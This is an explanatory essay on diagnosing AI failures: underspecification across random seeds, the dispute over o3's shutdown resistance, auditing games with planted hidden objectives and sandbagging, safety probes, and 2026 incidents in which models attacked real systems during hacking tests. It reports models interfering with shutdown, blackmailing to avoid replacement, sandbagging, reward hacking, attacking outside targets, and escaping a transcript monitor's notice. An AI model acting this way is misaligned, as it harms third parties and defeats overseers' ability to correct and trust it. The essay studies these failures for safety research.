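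They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose the early case counts show growth of 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, but it fits β = 0.45 and *D* = 4 equally well. The two versions make very different forecasts. The share of the population infected at the peak is

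1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*

which gives 30% for the first pair of values and 12% for the second. No amount of checking against early case counts can reveal which forecast is better.

D'Amour and colleagues then retrained larger systems many times, changing little except the seed. They compared how much results varied on an ordinary test with how much they varied on a stress test, which checks behaviour the ordinary test leaves out. For the two language tasks, they used 100 versions of BERT. The stress tests for these tasks measured how closely a model's associations between occupations and gender followed the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

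| Task | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, 50 ResNet-50 models | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Recognising objects, 30 larger BiT models | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | Correlation with people's scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women: 0.3 to 0.7 |
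| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women: 0.26 to 0.51 |

Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which of the image models would do best on the stress tests. In a medical example, the researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the models had confidence scores that were almost equally accurate on the four camera types used in training, but differed markedly in accuracy on a fifth. A similar study of skin conditions gave less convincing evidence, because chance could explain much of the difference between models across skin types.

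Retraining with new seeds also helps to diagnose a failure. Sometimes a model fails because its training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in such data, so any model that scores as well as possible will use them, whatever its seed. If retrained models instead differ widely in how badly they fail, the data cannot have fully determined the behaviour.

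The 100 BERT models' scores on swaps varied enormously, so how a model trained on MNLI handles swaps depends largely on its random seed. On passives, all 100 scored between 0% and 4%. Passives were also the structure on which the added swaps made little difference, which is further evidence that these failures have a different cause. However, a failure that appears with every seed could come from the data, the model's design or the earlier training on general text, and retraining with new seeds cannot distinguish between these.

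This method is expensive. Fine-tuning BERT 100 times was feasible for a university group in 2019, but even D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, repeated the much longer first stage of BERT's training only five times. Few developers could afford to train one of today's largest models several times to explain one failed test, and outsiders cannot do it.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

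Outsiders can change the prompt, though, and a 2025 dispute shows how much this can settle. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) described experiments at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. The researchers gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would be shut down, which would prevent it from finishing.

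OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

Schlatter and colleagues wrote that they could not say for certain why the models resisted shutdown. The models might have had a preference for survival, or training might have taught them to complete tasks whatever the obstacles. They might also have been imitating stories about AI. Some readers suggested the simpler explanation that the models had been instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were not told which instruction took priority.

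Palisade tested this last idea with prompts that made the priority explicit. Interference became less common but did not stop. One model, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs, although its prompt told it to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Warning models that they would "never run again" substantially increased interference in every model tested. This increase seems to support survival as an explanation, but the warning also made the scenario less realistic, and the researchers thought the models probably recognised it as fiction.

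In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran their own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each condition in the table.

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
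| The same, plus a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

With the precedence instruction, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, whether or not the prompt included the warning about replacement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they thought models misreading ambiguous instructions was a real safety concern.

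The two groups' percentages are not directly comparable. Palisade counted a run as a failure only if the model prevented the shutdown, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. A model that looked around briefly and then complied would pass Palisade's test but fail Google DeepMind's. This explains how Gemini could comply every time in Palisade's study and 84% of the time in Google DeepMind's.

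Palisade's researchers later agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They also reported that the precedence instruction did not eliminate interference in every model. They argued that a tester who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard each side searched. Palisade had found its original result on about its second attempt.

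### What each change to the prompt established

The rise from 84% to 100% followed two changes to the prompt, and either could have contributed. Besides adding the precedence instruction, Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because they had noticed that it sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. One of Palisade's prompts had already said that shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction, yet Palisade's prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's in Google DeepMind's own test. A statement of priority may therefore not have been the decisive difference between them.

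To separate the effects of the two changes, a tester would have to try every combination, which here means four prompts. The same design would help interpret the results of the warnings about survival. Palisade's warning increased interference, whereas Google DeepMind's had no effect, but Google DeepMind gave its warning only alongside the precedence instruction. Compliance with that instruction was already 100%, so the results would not have shown a preference for survival that was too weak to override a clear instruction. Giving the same warning with the more ambiguous prompt, where compliance was 84%, could have revealed such a preference.

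The final condition in the table is therefore stronger evidence against a survival drive. The model still faced a shutdown and had no special instruction to allow it, but it had already finished its task. If it valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted at least occasionally. It never did in 1,000 runs, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests two other motives. Whenever it was told to comply and did not, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle it had to solve. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one participant compared the model to a player in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game, and who might assume that the announcement is part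 of the game. Moving the shutdown to the end removes both the unfinished task and the puzzling interruption, so this condition does not show which motive was at work.

A reader of Palisade's article tested another explanation, that the models act as if they were still in training and would be graded at the end. The reader rewrote the prompt so that it awarded points for doing the task, or for allowing the shutdown once a notice arrived. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini avoided it once. When the reader added a warning like Palisade's, that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice and the other two models never did. These results fit the explanation, but the reader had also clarified how to submit answers and had tried several versions of the prompt on two of the models.

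Some critics thought "ambiguity" was the wrong name for the cause. A model that has been shut down cannot finish its task, so a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. One commenter argued that o3 and Gemini were following this logic, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed it. On this view, the precedence instruction addresses only one result of this reasoning, which could also lead to other unwanted actions that no prompt has ruled out.

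The reply was that the source of the goal matters. The user can limit a goal that comes from the prompt by editing the prompt, but a goal from training may persist whatever the user writes. Another commenter suggested fine-tuning a model to have some goal, omitting the goal from the prompt, and seeing whether the model still resists shutdown. One of the researchers expected more resistance in that case. Commenters also pointed to a different scenario, in which Anthropic found that most models tried blackmail to avoid replacement even without an assigned goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning or from suspicion of the setup.

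### What the prompt leaves unexplained

Despite these disagreements, the experiments identified changes to the prompt's wording and timing that almost eliminated the behaviour, even though neither group had access to o3's weights or training data. These effects were far larger than chance variation between runs. People who build products on such a model can use these findings immediately, and investigators can study a real incident in the same way, by rerunning its transcript with one detail changed.

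But the prompt cannot be the whole cause. Palisade gave the same instructions to models from several companies, and when those instructions included allowing shutdown, only OpenAI's models interfered. Something about those models, presumably their training, made the difference. It may have been reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, which rewards a model for finishing. To test this, someone would have to train two versions of a model, with and without those rewards, much as Min and colleagues trained BERT with and without the added swaps, and only OpenAI could do that with o3.

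Other results from Palisade remain unexplained. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, yet moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the developer's part of the prompt made interference with shutdown more common. Setting o4-mini to reason for longer more than doubled its rate of interference, but this had little effect on most other models. These experiments show that both changes can affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show how the model's processing produces those effects.

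Asking the models why they had acted this way did not help much. They often answered that they were trying to finish the task, which may be true, but one answered that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown when it had been told the opposite. A model's explanation of its behaviour is another output, so testers need independent evidence before treating it as a diagnosis.

A newer finding raises the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported on April 3 that researchers at the University of California had found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect one another, be generally averse to harming other agents, or even feel something like solidarity with other AIs. A controlled experiment could narrow this down by replacing the threatened model with an ordinary database. If models protected the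 database from deletion just as often, none of these explanations would be needed, but if they protected only other models, all three would remain possible.

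## Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers could argue at length about why o3 resisted shutdown because nobody knew the true cause. In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model themselves, so they know what there is to find. They then give the model to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and compare the auditors' findings with the planted flaw. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

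Researchers who run auditing games know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate what share the auditors found. Developers' accounts of released systems lack this figure.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in a training signal to get high scores, and trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams detected the objective.

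Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for that chance. A team also cannot repeat the same game, because it knows the answer after the first attempt.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that chats with a model, analyses its training data and examines its internal activity. Working alone, the agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the copies' results were independent, four copies would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeded, so the many copies probably pursued the same wrong ideas, or the pooling missed some right answers.

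The agent's success depended heavily on tools that outside auditors of a commercial model seldom have. Anthropic found that two kinds were key to winning: interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into something an auditor can read, and tools that search the training data by meaning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

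Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. One commenter worried that the agents had found self-promotion but missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, such as hard-coding the answers to programming tests. This is probably because self-promotion can appear in almost any conversation, whereas hard-coding requires a suitable programming task.

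### When some of the models are innocent

An auditor who knows that a model has a flaw can keep looking until they find something, but in a real audit the model may be fine. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had to identify which models sandbagged.

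The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows the percentage probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After training access |
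|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92 | 92 |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25 | 96 |
| Maple | Innocent | 91 | 49 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of task | 93 | 49 |
| Yew | Innocent | 95 | 95 |

Under the game's rules, the auditors classified one model correctly at first and two at the end. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. Cedar's wrong answers were much like those of a genuinely weaker model, so the transcripts did not look suspicious.

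The white-box probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also set them off, and the auditors did not trust them. Training worked better. A single correct example of a task restored a sandbagger's full performance on it. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on the task where Oak sandbagged. Later analysis suggested that it would have exposed Oak, so part of the failure came from choosing the wrong tests to run first.

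*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Coin tosses would get all five right only 3% of the time. But the researchers had not trained these models to hide their sabotage. Both studies had very few models and auditors, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often audits miss flaws or raise false alarms.

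### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection to compare auditing tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this second stage, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

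The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model in each condition and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Successful attempts, in per cent |
|---|---|
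| None | 35.5 |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Unusual ways of prompting, used directly by the agent | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Forcing the opening words of answers, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3 |

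The three best tools used unusual ways of prompting that barely helped when the agent applied them itself. The difference was that the tools had a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and return the results. In this case, covering more inputs did help to find failures. All three are black-box tools, although an ordinary chat service would not let a user control the model's text in these ways.

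White-box tools gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and then on the weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then on the weaker concealment, and lowered the success rate by nearly four points after the stronger concealment. On the hardest models to audit, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

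These findings may be compatible with the importance of interpretability in the Marks game. Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on that game, and the document-trained models were the ones that white-box tools helped to audit. AuditBench also had no tool for searching the training data.

The test behind these success rates was lenient in that every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who received ten guesses from each audit would need further tests to find out which, if any, were correct.

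### From evidence to a finding

Tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by having a judge model examine each tool's output separately for signs of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check helped the agent little, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often did not use a tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without generated prompts, it never used that tool. Other tools distracted it. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Petri's summaries increased the agent's success at finding excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But they reduced its success at finding a planted concern for animal welfare from 60 runs to 37, because the agent relied on the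 summaries and explored less for itself.

The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model hard-coded answers when it could not solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and did not test for hard-coding.

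The same tool helped the agent find a different planted behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. The tool's features pointed to AI regulation, and the agent then found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. With generated prompts, it found the bias in 15 of 16. White-box evidence can therefore suggest a failure that nobody suspected, but an auditor still has to recognise the hint and design a test for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap.

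### Models that pass the tests but give way

The theorems on finite testing assume that two models can behave identically in every test but differ elsewhere. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models that nearly meet this condition. They altered three small open models so that each matched its safe original in behavioural tests. The altered models refused direct requests for harmful content at least as reliably as the originals, and jailbreak prompts revealed no consistent difference.

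A fixed probe of internal activity also failed to distinguish the altered models from their originals. It separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both. But when the researchers disturbed the models' internal state, the altered models complied with harmful requests far more often than the originals did under the same disturbance. Random disturbances of matched size had much less effect.

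Jiang and colleagues present this as an existence proof. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and a small check of publicly released models found no large gap of this kind. They also do not claim that prompts alone would be enough to exploit the weakness, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone can modify them after release. The behavioural tests accurately measured how the altered models answered the tested prompts, but neither the tests nor a probe that only observed the model showed how easily someone with access to the model could change those answers.

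### Whether a probe measures the right thing

Like a behavioural test, a probe needs an expectation and an oracle. Suppose someone asks a model for a graphic description of domestic violence and it refuses. A probe that detects harmful requests should give a high score, and a probe that predicts harmful responses should give a low one. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly identical example, in which the request probe scored 0.998 and the separately trained response probe scored 0.069. A developer who treated the request probe's score as a measure of the model's behaviour would record a safe refusal as a failure.

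They compared probes with judge models that read both the request and the response. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table covers requests with and without signs of an evaluation.

| What the score had to identify | Probe | Three judges pooled | Best single judge |
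|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| Harmful responses | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.842 |

The probes were excellent at recognising harmful requests, but had no advantage in predicting harmful responses. Their results also looked better or worse depending on the comparison. They scored about 0.40 higher than a simple program that searched responses for refusal phrases. Compared with the best single judge, they scored 0.018 higher on requests and 0.010 lower on responses. Li and colleagues chose both the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the results, so these small gaps are only exploratory.

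The test data were also flawed, because item numbers in the evaluation prompts correlated with the right labels and some requests appeared in both training and testing. Li and colleagues fixed both problems and trained new probes to predict harmful responses directly, using the model's internal activity from before it began its answer. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.983 on four models. On Llama, the AUROC was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so that probe must have detected more than whether the request was harmful.

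Probes can therefore predict behaviour well if researchers train and check them for that purpose, but this success may not carry over to other settings. On requests that mixed languages, the older probes did little better than chance, and training on ten languages did not help. In a test with different personas, response length alone predicted the labels for Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, so a probe could have scored well without detecting anything about safety. The labels also came from judge models, which agreed poorly in a test of sycophancy, with an average agreement score of 0.44.

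Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how strongly particular patterns of internal activity affected a model's behaviour, and the methods disagreed in all four model families. A probe may therefore predict a harmful response correctly without identifying what produces it. More broadly, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

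### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because researchers train them in deliberately, whereas the sycophancy was a side effect of training for something else. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. Some of their own successes in finding flaws seem to depend on traces of the training. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment. Another model was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had it write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. A bias that built up gradually over millions of user ratings might leave no such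 obvious clue.

Planted flaws could also be harder to find than flaws that arise without being planted. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained sandbagging in directly, so their models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that arrived at underperforming through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes.

Planting a flaw in a model can damage its other abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, the altered models averaged 85.7% for conversation quality and 46.7% for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them with the same rules but a different method recovered much of the loss.

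Planting a flaw can damage a model's other abilities, and this damage is linked to what auditors find, though not always in the same direction. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in models that answered medical questions, then audited 163 of them. The audits revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each altered model's knowledge, conversation, reasoning and internal activity against the original. They list the Marks game and AuditBench among studies that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared, although AuditBench also checked whether its models had become worse at following instructions.

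*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests the effect of training methods more directly, using 61 altered models. Changing the training method or the way the researchers generated the data substantially changed how much interpretability tools revealed, even when the behaviour was equally strong. The tools' overall performance was limited and depended on extras such as a reference model for comparison. A success rate from one collection of planted flaws therefore cannot be used as the detection rate for another, let alone for natural flaws.

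Researchers could make planted flaws more realistic by letting them develop during training that resembles how developers train their models. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) takes this approach and describes a trade-off. Training a model on demonstrations reliably produces the intended behaviour but gives no evidence that the behaviour would arise by accident, while more realistic training gives researchers less control over the resulting behaviour.

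Auditors have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its agents discovered several notable behaviours in Claude models before release, including a tendency for conversations to drift towards "spiritual bliss". Because no complete list of these models' flaws exists, nobody can calculate what share the agents missed.

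## Investigations of single incidents

Unless researchers planted a model's failure deliberately, investigators have no known cause to check their explanations against. Two organisations faced this problem in 2026, after AI models attacked real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in the company's own testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated another in its tests. Both organisations had full transcripts, so they knew what the models had done and could concentrate on why.

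### Anthropic's four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
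|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one company's database | They were part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user data | They were real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
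| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's machine | They were part of the exercise |

Finding the incidents took several attempts. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

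In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, reasoning that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It instead blamed biased reasoning, where the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, where they kept trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

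The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model attacked only because of an honest mistake, it should stop when it sees good evidence that its target is real, whereas a model with biased reasoning might explain the evidence away.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, which does not include everything that influences them. To check how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence, investigators showed separate copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies rated 79% of the responses as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% of them as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% came from real systems.

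Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs of a real system. But the gap does not prove bias by itself, because the copies had not seen the instructions that ruled out internet access. A model that trusts those instructions has some reason to interpret an ambiguous response as simulated. The passages where Mythos 5 noticed the problem and carried on are harder to excuse. At one point it wrote that uploading its package to the real public repository would be an unacceptable real-world attack, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

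Investigators can also cut a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and read the model's answer. Anthropic used this method at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model chose its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, almost none did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The share rose to about 40% after a context compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can continue.

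The main weakness of questioning a model after an incident is that its answers depend on how the investigator phrases the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when investigators presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system. When investigators asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had none. The follow-up question may have raised a point the model had not considered during the attack, so the answer is poor evidence of what it was doing at the time.

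### Replaying a transcript with one change

In resampling, investigators change something in the transcript, let the model continue from that point, and repeat this many times. The method does not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic added stronger evidence that the target was a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This is strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation.

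The model's view of its situation still mattered. When the transcript included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 responded to different changes. The table shows how often it went on to access the real company's system.

| Change to the transcript | Replays with further access, in per cent |
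|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67 |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23 |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. Making real systems easier to recognise would have done little to prevent either incident.

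The research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes, however, that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still stop eventually, if the chances are independent.

The exercises themselves were part of the cause, much as faults in the surrounding software caused the Claude Code problems. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model could not finish its task. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from the point where the target disappeared, with an added instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task every time. The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end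 the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it.

Edited transcripts cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly, and they still contain the model's earlier misbehaviour, which it may continue. Anthropic measured this effect by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

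### Searching the training record

Only the developer can search for a cause in training. Anthropic used language models to look for biased reasoning in training episodes from five models, including Mythos 5, and flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes. Most were flagged for mild forms, such as arguing that a rule did not matter because the tests would not check it. The rates did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward the behaviour.

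A rarer pattern looked more like the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no available solution. The websites were in fact simulated, but Anthropic suspects that such training may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

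The company found no definitive root cause and could not fully explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. Comparing models was difficult because each had been trained on a different mixture of tasks.

An experiment with two versions of one model came closer to identifying a training cause. Anthropic uses some training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them, and released the second because employees found it more usable. After the incident, it resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a broader set of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

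| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more of these tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Because the models had the same starting point, comparing them gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models would. The comparison shows that a different kind of training would have reduced the problem, but not what produced the score of 5.2 in the first place. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins went further and found a reward that favoured the unwanted behaviour.

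Anthropic also showed that training a model on tasks that encourage reward hacking can produce similar attacks. It had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 this way. In a simulation based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did. Reward hacking is therefore a plausible cause of the real incidents, but the experiment does not establish that it was the cause in Mythos 5.

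### Why the audits gave no warning

Before the incidents, Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for joining a price-fixing scheme in a simulated business, despite having earlier called the practice unethical. But the company's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its testers knew about the failure mode but had not thought to test a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

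The tests Anthropic did run were also too insensitive. When it compared the two versions of Mythos 5, the version it later released did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

Anthropic found the failure easily once it had built the missing test. In 150 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often it would occur in use.

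An existing monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning that helped investigators explain the incident also led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

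### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI found its own incident in July 2026, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, a model acted against real people or organisations.

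AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. In the most serious run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

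Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the model to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

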